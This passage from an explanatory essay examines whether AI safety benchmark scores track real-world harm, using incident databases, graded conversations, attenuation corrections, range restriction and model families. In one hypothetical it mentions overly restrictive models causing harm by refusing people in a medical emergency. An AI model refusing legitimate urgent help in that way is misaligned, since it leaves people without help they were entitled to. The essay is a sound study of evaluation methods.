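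This may mean that AI became safer to use. But Trout and colleagues also suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database grew as AI became routine, which would lower the ratio even if nothing had become safer. Their comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by only about 12 per cent. Increased effort to find violations could have hidden a larger improvement. Trout and colleagues excluded an automated mass removal of links to shared conversations from OpenAI's 2024 figures, because it made up over 80 per cent of the moderation measures that the company took on its own initiative.

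Trends in reported harm are easier to defend than comparisons between models. If a company detects 40 per cent of harmful events every year, its reported rate will rise and fall in proportion to the actual rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one period with the next. A correlation between benchmark scores and reported harm across companies depends on a different assumption, that detection does not vary with benchmark scores, which steady detection within each company does not guarantee.

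### Bounds when reports are missing

Nobody knows what share of harmful events goes unreported, but it is still possible to say which harm rates are compatible with the reports. If a share u of the events is missing, then

actual rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − u)

Suppose model A has 12 reported events per million conversations and model B has 20, and we are confident that at least half of all events get reported for each model. A's actual rate is then between 12 and 24, and B's is between 20 and 40. These ranges overlap, so we can't be certain that B is more harmful. If we also assumed that the same share of events gets reported for both models, B's rate would be two-thirds higher than A's, whatever that share is.

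The ranges widen quickly as the possible share of missing reports grows. If as few as one event in ten might be reported, A's range becomes 12 to 120 and B's 20 to 200. We could be sure that B was worse only if its reported rate were more than ten times A's. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, and Srivastava and Sah recommend them for studies based on incident databases. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds do not narrow as more reports are collected through the same channels.

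Suppose an outsider knows only that the three companies reporting 36, 32 and 24 events per million each detected at least 20 per cent of their events. The true rates could then be 36 to 180, 32 to 160 and 24 to 120 respectively. These ranges include the actual rates of 40, 80 and 120, but also the reverse, 120, 80 and 40, so the correlation with the benchmark could be anything from −1 to 1.

Mengesha and colleagues do not give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. In this formula, a range that wide means the missing share could exceed 99 per cent. They use the databases as a lower bound on harm. This is reasonable if the entries record actual harm, but the AI Incident Database also includes reports of alleged harm and near misses, and three of its twelve matches on self-harm in 2025 were reports of safety tests.

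Comparing two databases can give some idea of how many cases are missing. If one lists 20 cases, another lists 30 and they share 10, the second contains half of the first one's cases. It may then contain half of all cases, which would make the total 60. This method works only if the databases collect their cases independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on the news, so an incident that no journalist heard about would be missing from both. They therefore share more cases than independent sources would, and the estimated total would be too low.

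### Rare events in graded conversations

Graded conversations avoid most of these filters, because the researcher draws the sample and knows its size. Their main weakness is that serious harm is rare. Suppose the true rates of twenty models average 10 harmful replies per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 5. If harmful replies occur independently, the number in each sample follows a Poisson distribution, so chance again adds a variance equal to the expected count.

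With 100,000 replies per model, real differences between models give the count of harmful replies a variance of 25 and chance adds 10 on average, so the reliability is 25 ÷ 35, or 0.71. With 10,000 replies, the average count is 1, the two variances are 0.25 and 1, and the reliability is only 0.20. A model with an average rate of harm would then have a 37 per cent chance of showing no harmful replies. With a million replies, the variances are 2,500 and 100, and the reliability rises to 0.96.

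What matters is the number of harmful replies the sample can be expected to contain. As long as the standard deviation of the true rates is half their average,

reliability = m ÷ (m + 4)

where m is the average expected count per model. A reliability of 0.90 takes 36 harmful replies per model. If the harm occurs once in ten million replies, that means grading 360 million replies for each model. Few researchers could do this, so they tend to count more common misbehaviour and assume that it goes along with the rare disasters.

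Harmful replies may also come in clusters, for instance when one user keeps asking for the same thing. If the sample consists of whole conversations and harmful replies always come five at a time, the variance due to chance is five times as large. Reliability with 100,000 replies then falls from 0.71 to 0.33. One way to avoid overstating the evidence is to count harmful conversations instead of harmful replies.

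The grader is a bigger problem here than on a benchmark, because almost every reply in real use is harmless. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000 will produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies, alongside 10 real cases. Even if it catches every real case and makes false alarms at the same rate for every model, the reliability falls to 0.19. If it makes twice as many false alarms for one model as for another, the extra 100 flags will be much larger than any real difference between them. Checking the roughly 110 flagged replies per model by hand removes most of the false alarms if the reviewers judge well, but finding harmful replies that the grader missed requires reading a sample of the unflagged ones too.

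A conversation log may also not show who was harmed. Most of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues examined harmed people who had not been using the AI system. For example, a log may contain the request for a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, but not what happened when the picture spread around her school.

### Trials with users

A controlled trial can show whether people can do more with a model than with a search engine. Grading the model's replies doesn't show this, because a grader will mark an explanation of how to make a poison as harmful even if the same explanation is on the first page of a web search. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only a search engine, then compare what the two groups manage to do, as they have for laboratory work in biology. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce is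 due to the model.

For ethical reasons, studies with human participants use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and researchers have to assume that success at one indicates success at the other. A fair share of participants must also be able to complete the task, or the study can't detect a difference between groups. With 200 participants in each group, a rise in the success rate from 20 to 30 per cent would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. A harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 would probably not occur at all in a study of this size.

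Trials are therefore a poor source of data for correlations across models. Giving each of twenty models its own group of 200 would take 4,000 participants, plus a control group. Even then, each model's success rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the trial could rank the models reliably only if their effects on users differed by considerably more than that.

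## How much can noise lower a correlation, and can the loss be undone?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for the factor by which random error shrinks a correlation, and proposed dividing the observed correlation by this factor to recover the true one. This works well with many cases and fairly reliable measures, but with twenty models and a noisy count of harmful events, the corrected correlation could be far from the true one.

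### Why noise shrinks a correlation

A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average product of each model's distances from the two averages. Noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases the standard deviations. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) derive the formula this way for biological data in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*.

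Let the benchmark score be B + e and the event count H + f, where B and H are the true scores and e and f the random errors. The covariance then has four parts:

cov(score, count) = cov(B, H) + cov(B, f) + cov(e, H) + cov(e, f)

If the errors correlate neither with the true scores nor with each other, the last three parts are zero and only cov(B, H) remains. The standard deviations do change. Reliability is the real share of the variance, so the standard deviation of B is that of the scores multiplied by the square root of their reliability, and the same goes for H and the counts. Substituting these into the definition of a correlation gives

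observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of counts)

In the twenty-model case, the scores have a variance of 25, of which 21 is real, and the counts have a variance of 18, of which 9 is real. If the true correlation is 0.39, the covariance is 0.39 × √21 × √9, or about 5.4. To get the observed correlation, we divide that by the standard deviations with noise included, √25 × √18, or about 21.2, which gives 0.25.

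A modest amount of noise can hide a real link if researchers use a cut-off. Saccenti and colleagues simulated a common practice in biology, treating two substances as linked only if their correlation exceeds 0.6. Noise with about 15 per cent of the real variance was enough to push a real link's correlation below the cut-off.

To reduce the shrinkage, the institute has to measure each model better. If it tested 2,000 models with the same number of prompts and conversations for each, it would get a more precise estimate of 0.25 but be no closer to 0.39.

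Psychologists have struggled with this problem in tests of the ability to ignore distractions. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink in which a word such as "red" appears. In the flanker test, they respond to a symbol and ignore its neighbours. Published correlations between the two range from about −0.05 to 0.23, although both are meant to measure the same ability. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) analysed 24 sets of results and found that the noise in a single trial was typically about eight times as large as the real differences between people. With 100 trials per condition, this noise reduces a correlation to about 0.44 times its true value. In a simulated example with 200 people, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33.

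The weak correlations could therefore hide a strong link, but they could also be accurate. Rouder and colleagues reanalysed a study of more than 200 people with a statistical model that separates noise from real differences. For one pair of tests, the plausible range for the correlation still ran from −0.27 to 0.39.

### The ceiling

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the highest correlation we can expect to observe is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

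| Reliability of the benchmark | Reliability of the outcome measure | Expected correlation if the link is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

We calculated earlier that a 200-item test has a reliability of about 0.7, and a sample of 10,000 graded replies per model has a reliability of about 0.2. With these reliabilities, a benchmark that tracked risk perfectly would show an expected correlation of 0.37, although a single study could find a higher one by chance. Making the benchmark perfectly reliable would raise the expected correlation to 0.45. Keeping the 200-item test but grading 100,000 replies per model would raise it to about 0.7.

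Improving a measure brings little gain once its reliability reaches about 0.80, according to *A standard for test reliability in group research*. Going from there to perfect reliability would raise a correlation by at most 12 per cent, for example from 0.50 to 0.56.

The ceiling can change how we read a result. In the meta-analysis *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, ratings of people's attractiveness from static and dynamic images correlated at 0.70. That is almost as high as possible, because when raters repeat such ratings, their first and second ratings correlate at only about 0.73. Without knowing this ceiling, we might square 0.70 and conclude that about half of the variation in one set of ratings has nothing to do with the other.

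### Correcting the twenty-model result

To correct for attenuation, we turn the formula round:

estimated true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of scores × reliability of counts)

Correcting for reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.5 raises the institute's correlation from 0.25 to 0.39. We have to divide both ends of the confidence interval by the same factor, which widens it from [−0.22, 0.62] to [−0.33, 0.96].

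Suppose the institute had used only 200 prompts and 10,000 conversations per model, giving reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and had again found a correlation of 0.25. The corrected correlation is 0.67, which would be a strong link, but its interval runs from −0.58 to 1.67. Since no correlation can exceed 1, this rules out only a strongly negative link. The benchmark might track risk perfectly, not track it at all, or even tend to rank safer models as more dangerous.

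The correction moves the estimate away from zero and widens the confidence interval by the same factor. An interval that contains zero still contains it afterward, so the correction can't make an insignificant result significant. The formula estimates only how much noise shrank the correlation on average, and it can't restore the information about individual models that the noise destroyed.

If a study of 200 models also finds a correlation of 0.25, but with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.29, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.44. That interval excludes a strong link, so noise cannot be the main reason for the weak correlation. Including more models can make up for low reliability, but models are scarce. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, a study that observed 0.25 would need about 600 models to estimate the true correlation to within 0.2.

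We can also calculate how noisy the measures would have to be for noise alone to explain the weak correlation. A true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.25 if the product of the two reliabilities is about 0.10. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.84, the reliability of the event counts would have to be only 0.12. Someone who claims that the link is strong and the data are just noisy has to defend a figure that low, or argue that the sample of models was unrepresentative by chance.

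Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave language models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and had the models predict each student's answers to six others. The larger models appeared to exaggerate the correlations between questionnaires. Noise in the students' answers could have created this appearance by weakening the human correlations, so the researchers applied the correction to them. Models with at least 7 billion parameters still exaggerated the corrected correlations by a factor of 1.19 to 1.39, so noise accounted for only part of the gap.

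A correlation corrected for noise in both measures, even if accurate, doesn't tell a regulator how well the existing benchmark predicts harm, because the regulator has to decide using the noisy score. Noise in the event counts, however, makes the benchmark look worse at predicting risk than it is. We should therefore correct only for the noise in the event counts, which gives 0.25 ÷ √0.5, or 0.35.

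The same confusion can arise when people compare software with human judges. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a corrected correlation of 0.83 for a program that scores language learners' fluency. A single trained rater's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters, but that figure is uncorrected, so comparing it with 0.83 would unfairly favor the program.

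### When the reliabilities are uncertain too

The intervals for the twenty and the 200 models treat the reliabilities as known, but the institute has to estimate them from the same few models. It gets the reliability of 0.5 from the variance of twenty event counts. If the counts follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval for that reliability runs from about 0.14 to 0.77. Even if the observed 0.25 were exact, the corrected correlation could then be anywhere between roughly 0.3 and 0.7.

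*Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives an interval for the true correlation that allows for error in the observed correlation and in both reliabilities. To decide whether a true correlation of, say, 0.9 is plausible, the method considers every combination of an observed correlation and two reliabilities that would imply 0.9, and finds the one that fits the data best. If even that combination fits badly, the method excludes 0.9. The interval contains all the values that are not excluded.

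In an example with 100 participants, an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, Moss's interval for the corrected correlation runs from −0.16 to just under 1. The usual Hunter-Schmidt formula treats the reliabilities as known and gives about 0.02 to 0.78. Because this narrower interval excludes zero, a researcher using it would report a link, even though the data don't settle the question under Moss's method.

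Some of the extra width arises because Moss's method is conservative. In simulations, intervals of this kind contained the true correlation about 99 per cent of the time instead of the intended 95. The Hunter–Schmidt intervals contained it only 82 per cent of the time on average. They performed well with 400 participants, badly with fewer, and very badly with fewer than 200. The smallest samples Moss simulated had 50 participants, more than twice the number of models the institute has.

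### Corrected correlations above 1

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied Spearman's formula to two measures of how difficult an image is for a model to learn. The images came from 100 classes, with about 500 training images in each. Both measures change when the model is retrained from a different random starting point, so Li and Ni averaged each measure over two training runs and corrected the correlation between the two measures within each class. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1. The most extreme had a magnitude of about 24,000.

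The trouble comes from dividing by an estimated reliability close to zero. To estimate reliability, Li and Ni compared how much an image's scores differed between runs with how much the average scores differed between images. When these two differences are about equal, the estimate is near zero. Chance can then make it negative, and one of their estimates was −0.06.

Li and Ni prove that using separate training runs for the correlation and the reliabilities, so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both, doesn't fix the problem. Under mild conditions, the mean squared error of the corrected correlation (the average squared distance from the true value) is infinite, even if we count only cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive.

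This happens because an estimated reliability can be close to zero. An estimate between 0.01 and 0.02 is about half as likely as one between 0.02 and 0.04, but it makes the square of the corrected correlation about twice as large, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. The range from 0.005 to 0.01 adds that amount again, as does each further range half the size of the one before, so the total grows without limit.

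This is less of a problem in large studies. As long as the actual reliabilities are above zero, the chance of an estimate very close to zero falls exponentially as the number of cases grows. It matters most in small studies with noisy measures, and most comparisons of benchmarks with real harm would be of this kind.

Replacing impossible corrected correlations with 1 or −1 keeps the error finite, but the estimate can still be poor. Li and Ni simulated studies with 50 cases, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4. The mean squared error was 0.52 with this fix and 0.12 with no correction at all.

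A corrected correlation above 1 shows that at least one of the inputs is wrong. The observed correlation may be too high by chance, a reliability estimate may be too low, or the two measures may share errors. A value above 1 does not show that the benchmark and the outcome measure the same thing. Rouder and colleagues simulated studies with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, with about 10 per cent above 1.

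Correcting for noise can produce an impossible correlation, one above 1, even when the benchmark has no link to harm. In the twenty-model study, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, this happens whenever the observed correlation is above 0.37. If there were no link, chance would produce an observed correlation that high about one time in twenty.

In a large study, a corrected value slightly above 1 can still be good evidence of a strong link. Moss gives the example of two questionnaires on how 488 sixth-graders saw themselves. The answers correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected value is 1.03. Moss's interval runs from 0.84 to 1. The estimate also depends on the measure of reliability, which here was Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is based on how well a test's questions agree with one another. According to a simulation that Moss cites, it can come out in the mid 0.50s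 when the actual reliability is 0.70. If that happened with both questionnaires, the corrected value would be 0.81.

### When to correct

Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, at the 10 per cent level by default. If either is not, the researcher reports the observed correlation and states that no correction was made. Otherwise, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities' upper confidence limits rather than their estimates. This tends to make the correction too small, but it keeps the corrected correlation from becoming extremely large. With 20 cases and three repetitions of each measurement, the rule can multiply a correlation by at most 1.56.

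We can apply a similar test to the institute's event counts. With 10,000 conversations per model, the counts have an average of 1 and a variance of 1.25. Twenty equally harmful models would show at least that much variance about one time in five, so the reliability of 0.2 is not clearly above zero, and the institute should report the uncorrected correlation of 0.25. With 100,000 conversations per model, the average is 9 and the variance is 18. Equally harmful models would show that much variance less than one time in a hundred, so these counts pass the test.

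In the simulations, the rule rarely did harm and helped mainly in large studies. With 500 cases, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 cases, it left the correlation uncorrected 94 per cent of the time.

However, an uncorrected result is not evidence of a weak link. When the true correlation was 0.8 and there were 50 cases, the rule left the correlation uncorrected in 86 per cent of the simulated studies. The observed correlation in such studies averages only about 0.16, so the reported figure was usually far too low. Another method, which uses simulation to set a minimum value for the reliabilities, had a lower mean squared error in this case (0.29 against 0.42), but a much higher one when there was no link (0.19 against 0.03). Which method is better therefore depends on the true correlation, which the researcher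 is trying to estimate.

### What the correction assumes

The derivation dropped the covariance between the errors in the two measures, which is a mistake if the same judge model grades the benchmark replies and the real conversations. Suppose actual safety on the test and actual harm in use are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1 across models. The judge's bias against some models' style adds the same error, with a variance of 0.3, to both results. Each result also has its own random error with a variance of 0.2. The covariance is then 0.3 and each result has a variance of 1.5, so the results correlate at 0.20 even though the underlying properties are unrelated.

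Correcting for unreliability makes this worse. The judge's error repeats in every run and so counts as real variance, which gives an estimated reliability of 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.87, and raises the corrected correlation to 0.23. A shared error can also change the correlation's sign. If safety and harm actually correlated at −0.2, the institute would observe about +0.07. Saccenti and colleagues also show that an error that raises one measure and lowers the other can weaken a positive correlation or make it negative.

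In Li and Ni's image data, the errors in the two difficulty measures correlated at 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Li and Ni therefore took the two measures from different runs. Over all 50,000 images, this gave an observed correlation of 0.64 and a corrected one of 0.88. Two other estimation methods gave 0.93 and a range of 0.89 to 0.98. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the correction is accurate, because the true value is unknown.

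The institute could also use different judges for the test and the conversations. This would help only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, and different judges often make the same ones.

The reliabilities also have to come from the same kind of models, under the same conditions, as the correlation being corrected. Suppose the institute takes the benchmark's reliability of 0.84 from a study of varied models but compares twenty near-copies, for which the reliability is only 0.5. It will correct the observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.39 instead of 0.50. A reliability figure that is too low would inflate the corrected correlation.

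Researchers who study intelligence and job performance have long disagreed about using reliabilities borrowed from other studies. Many of the original studies didn't report how reliable their performance ratings were, so Hunter and Schmidt used figures from the few that did. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* recounts that they arrived at 0.60 and that other psychologists were sceptical. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 raises a correlation by 29 per cent, while correcting for one of 0.80 raises it by only 12 per cent. In the meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.96 with a reliability of 0.73, but 0.83 with a reliability of 0.84 taken from another study.

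Event counts also violate an assumption behind many confidence intervals, that the noise is equally large for every model. A count varies more by chance for a model with 19 expected events than for one with 2. The attenuation formula still works because it needs only the average noise variance, but the confidence intervals for the reliabilities are less robust. In Li and Ni's simulations, confidence limits that should have held 90 per cent of the time held only 79 to 84 per cent when the noise grew strongly with the score.

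The correction also can't recover a nonlinear relationship. Suppose very permissive models cause harm by helping with dangerous requests, and very restrictive ones cause harm by refusing to answer people in a medical emergency. Harm is then lowest for models with middling scores, and the correlation can be zero even without noise. Dividing zero by any reliability still gives zero, even though the scores are highly informative about risk. Researchers sometimes correlate the rankings of models instead of their scores, which handles curves that only rise or only fall. But *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the correction is only approximate for rank correlations.

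Finally, each repetition has to measure the same thing. Li and Ni trained an image classifier three times and compared the internal numbers it used to represent each image. The classifier can store the same information in a different arrangement each time it is trained. The reliability of the numbers was 0.003 before Li and Ni lined up the arrangements and 0.813 afterward. Correcting for noise with the first figure would have treated a mismatch between the runs as random error.

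### Rankings that depend on the prompt

A similar problem arises when testers average a benchmark score over different ways of prompting. Li and Ni tested 15 small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options, both with no solved examples in the prompt and with two. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples but lost by 16.6 with two. Both gaps were too large to be due to the chance selection of questions.

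If we treat the number of examples as noise, we average the two results and conclude that Qwen2-1.5B is better by 6.4 points. But which model is better depends on how people use them, and the average hides this. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals in 270 comparisons across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

Li and Ni recommend averaging over a condition only if its variants are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name one of them. Wording and answer order meet this test, but the number of examples doesn't, because researchers report it as part of the result. Li and Ni therefore compare models separately for each number of examples and name a winner only if the same model is clearly ahead both times. This method has somewhat less statistical power, producing a winner in 221 of the 270 comparisons, compared with 254 for averaging.

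The reversals may be less common than the count suggests, since 15 of the 16 involved Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Easy, that model's drop in accuracy disappeared when the examples came as earlier turns in a chat instead of as text before the question. These benchmarks test ability, and safety benchmarks may behave differently. But if a model's safety depends on the setting in the same way, it has a different true score in each setting. The institute would then have to correlate harm with the score from the setting most like real use, because neither more repetitions nor a correction for attenuation can turn an average over both settings into that score.

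## Can the choice of models or the safeguards around them hide a real link?

Even if the institute measured benchmark scores and harm without error, it could find a weak correlation for a benchmark that tracks risk well. The models it compares may be too similar, or differences in how companies deploy them may largely obscure the differences in their behaviour.

### Models that are too alike

Suppose benchmark scores correlate with harm at 0.6 across all models in use, from small free ones to the newest commercial ones. If a study includes only frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, and their scores have a third of the spread, the correlation among them will be about 0.24.

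If the variance of harm across all models is 1, a correlation of 0.6 means that differences in score account for 0.36 of it and other causes for 0.64. Among the frontier models, the standard deviation of the scores is a third as large, so the variance they account for falls to a ninth of 0.36, or 0.04. The other causes still contribute 0.64, which makes the total 0.68. The scores therefore account for about 6 per cent of the variance in harm among frontier models, and the correlation is the square root of that share, or 0.24.

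This effect is called range restriction. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the general formula:

restricted correlation = u × R ÷ √(1 + (u² − 1) × R²)

R is the correlation in the full group, and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the restricted group divided by their standard deviation in the full group. Less extreme restriction lowers the correlation less. In the twenty-model case, we assumed that similarity among the models lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.50, which would require a standard deviation only 23 per cent smaller than in the full group.

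Among the frontier models, each extra point on the benchmark still predicts as much extra harm as it does among all models, and the typical prediction error is the same. The correlation is lower because the frontier models' scores vary less, so they account for a smaller share of the differences in harm.

Karl Pearson worked out how to reverse the formula in 1903, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike made the method widely known in 1949:

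estimated R = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the restricted group and U is 1 ÷ u, which is 3 in our example. The formula turns an r of 0.24 back into 0.6. It needs harm data only for the restricted group. For the other models it needs just the spread of their scores, which the institute can find by running the benchmark on them. The result can't exceed 1, unlike a correlation corrected for noise, but it can be very uncertain. With twenty frontier models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.24 runs from −0.22 to 0.62, and the formula turns that into −0.57 to 0.92.

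### Testing Thorndike's formula

Researchers can rarely check such a correction, because they can't see how the people a test screened out would have performed. *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range* (Wiberg and Sundström, 2009) describes two exceptions. In one, the American Air Force let everyone who had taken its selection test start the training. Test scores correlated with later performance at 0.64 in the whole group, but at only 0.18 among those the Air Force would normally have admitted.

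The other case is the Swedish driving test. Learners normally have to pass a theory test before they take the practical one, but in 2006 a trial let 2,254 people take both whether or not they passed the theory test. The correlation between the theory score and the number of faults in practical driving was −0.28. Among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test, it was −0.12. Correcting this with Thorndike's formula gave −0.24, which recovered most of the loss.

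Gross and Fleischman explain in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the formula assumes harm rises in a straight line with the score, the scatter around that line is the same everywhere, and only the score determined which cases entered the study. Schonemann and Heene (2009) object in *Predictive validities* that researchers seldom test these assumptions. They would rather have universities admit a random sample of applicants regardless of score, which would make the correction unnecessary. The equivalent for AI would be to release randomly chosen models even if they had failed a safety test, and no regulator should agree to that for dangerous models.

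The last assumption fails for our frontier models, because the study chose them for being capable and recent, not for their safety scores. Hunter and colleagues call this indirect restriction and argue that it is the usual kind. If the scores also contain noise, Thorndike's formula corrects too little, because noise makes the selected group look more varied than it is. They estimate that this mistake led earlier reviews to understate the correlation between intelligence and job performance by about 25 per cent.

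Direct selection, where a company releases only models with good scores, causes a different problem. Some models will pass through luck, and a model with a mediocre true score needs more luck than one with a good true score. True scores and errors are then negatively correlated among the released models (−0.47 in an example by Hunter and colleagues), so a reliability calculated from those models means little. The institute should correct first for range restriction and then for noise in the scores, using a reliability from the full group of models.

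### Selection on several grounds

Companies rarely choose a model based on one score. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated a university that judges applicants on two characteristics, such as test scores and research experience. An applicant with a low test score gets in only if he is strong on the other characteristic, so test scores are less predictive among the students than among the applicants. If the university weights the two characteristics poorly, the correlation among the students could become negative.

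The same thing could happen to a safety benchmark. Suppose benchmark scores and expert assessments are unrelated, and each accounts for a quarter of the variance in harm. A regulator adds them together with equal weights and approves the best 23 per cent of models, the same share of applicants that Small's university admits. If scores, assessments and harm are all normally distributed, the correlation between benchmark scores and harm falls from 0.50 among all models to 0.19 among approved ones. This is because the approved models with bad scores are those that experts rated unusually safe. If the regulator gives the benchmark more weight than the assessments, models with bad scores need even better assessments to be approved, and the correlation falls further.

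### Choosing a wider range

A study can avoid some of this by including models that differ a lot. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare ways of testing how persuasive models are. This followed published advice to use at least ten models with a range of abilities when comparing benchmarks. Even so, the standard error of a rank correlation with fifteen models is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so the results could distinguish strong agreement from little or none, but not much more.

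The range of models studied can also be too wide. If the correlation is 0.3 among the models that a regulator has to judge, it would be 0.53 in a study of models with twice the spread. Much of that correlation could come from easy comparisons between toy models and commercial ones.

Whether 0.24 or 0.6 is the right figure for our frontier models depends on which models someone has to choose between. Schonemann and Heene object that corrected correlations make an admissions test look more useful for decisions than it is, because the test did poorly among the students researchers could observe and nobody knows that it does better elsewhere. This objection seems too strong for a university, which has to choose among all its applicants. But a regulator that only chooses between frontier models should use 0.24, because it will never compare models with the large differences that produce 0.6.

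### Ceilings and thresholds

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets the best possible score. If every model refuses every dangerous request in the test, the scores have no spread, and no formula can recover the differences between the models. Partial saturation lowers the correlation less than we might expect. Suppose the true correlation with harm is 0.6 and the distributions are bell-shaped. If the safest half of the models get the same perfect score, the measured correlation is 0.51. If nine-tenths of the models do, it is 0.31.

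Tests of dangerous abilities can also saturate at the top of the scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A more capable successor could not score higher. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, though its stated reason was that the model might have seen the old ones in training.

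Harm may also occur only above a threshold of ability. Suppose twenty models score from 1 to 20 on a test of hacking ability, and only the top scorer can complete a real attack. The benchmark then identifies the dangerous model perfectly, but the correlation between scores and the number of attacks is 0.38. Using ranks instead of scores gives the same result, because the other nineteen models tie at zero attacks. A study that ended before the twentieth model came out would have found no link.

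Thorndike's formula fails badly here. The correlation among the ten best models is 0.52, which is higher than among all twenty even though the range is half as wide. The formula would adjust it to 0.78, twice the actual correlation among all twenty.

### Models of one family

Most new models inherit data, weights or training methods from earlier ones, so a study of twenty models may contain far fewer than twenty independent cases. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from genetics to measure how closely models are related. The researchers compared how 111 open and 45 closed models continue the same fragments of text, and the resulting family tree largely matched what is known about the models' origins. They also used these similarities to predict benchmark scores. Because scores within a family can be highly correlated, they tested each prediction on a family they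 had left out entirely.

Biologists have the same difficulty with related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) points out that related species provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and in extreme cases no more than a single species. Suppose the twenty models come from four families of five, and that both scores and harm correlate at 0.8 between members of a family. The twenty models then provide as much information about the link between scores and harm as about 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or between five and six, independent models. The 95 per cent interval around the institute's correlation of 0.25 would run from about −0.7 to 0.9, instead of −0.22 to 0.62.

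Families can also hide a link altogether. Imagine two families of three models each:

| Family | Benchmark scores | Harmful events per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, 10 | 12, 14, 16 |
| B | 8, 11, 14 | 8, 10, 12 |

Within each family, the correlation between scores and harm is 1. Across all six models it is 0, because family A has better scores but more harm, perhaps because more of its users are in distress. A developer could rely on this benchmark to choose between two versions of its own model, but a regulator could not use it to compare companies.

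Linguists use hierarchical statistical models to estimate correlations between language families and within them separately. *Computational Typology* (2025) used such a model and found a clear link between two features of grammar across families, but could not determine whether the link also existed within families. A study of AI models would probably have the same limitation, since there are only a handful of major AI families.

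### From behaviour to harm

The distressed users of family A are an example of exposure. A model's behaviour is only one of several factors that determine how much harm it does:

risk = rate of bad behaviour × amount and kind of use × severity × share of events that safeguards let through

Taking logarithms turns the product of the four factors into a sum, so the variances of the logarithms add if the factors are independent. Suppose a benchmark measures the rate of bad behaviour perfectly, and the logarithms of the other three factors together have three times the variance of the logarithm of that rate. The rate then accounts for a quarter of the variance in log risk, so the correlation between log rate and log risk is √(1 ÷ 4), or 0.5, and improving the benchmark cannot raise it.

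If models typically differ from the average by a factor of 2 in how often they misbehave, the other factors together need to differ by a factor of only 3.3 to have three times the variance. The number of users alone can easily vary by more than that. Measuring harm per conversation adjusts for the number of users, but the result still depends on the kind of use, the severity and the safeguards.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on a pass–fail rate. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity. They propose a similar formula, in which expected harm is the benchmark failure rate times prevalence times severity. Prevalence here covers everything in real use that affects how likely a failure is to lead to harm.

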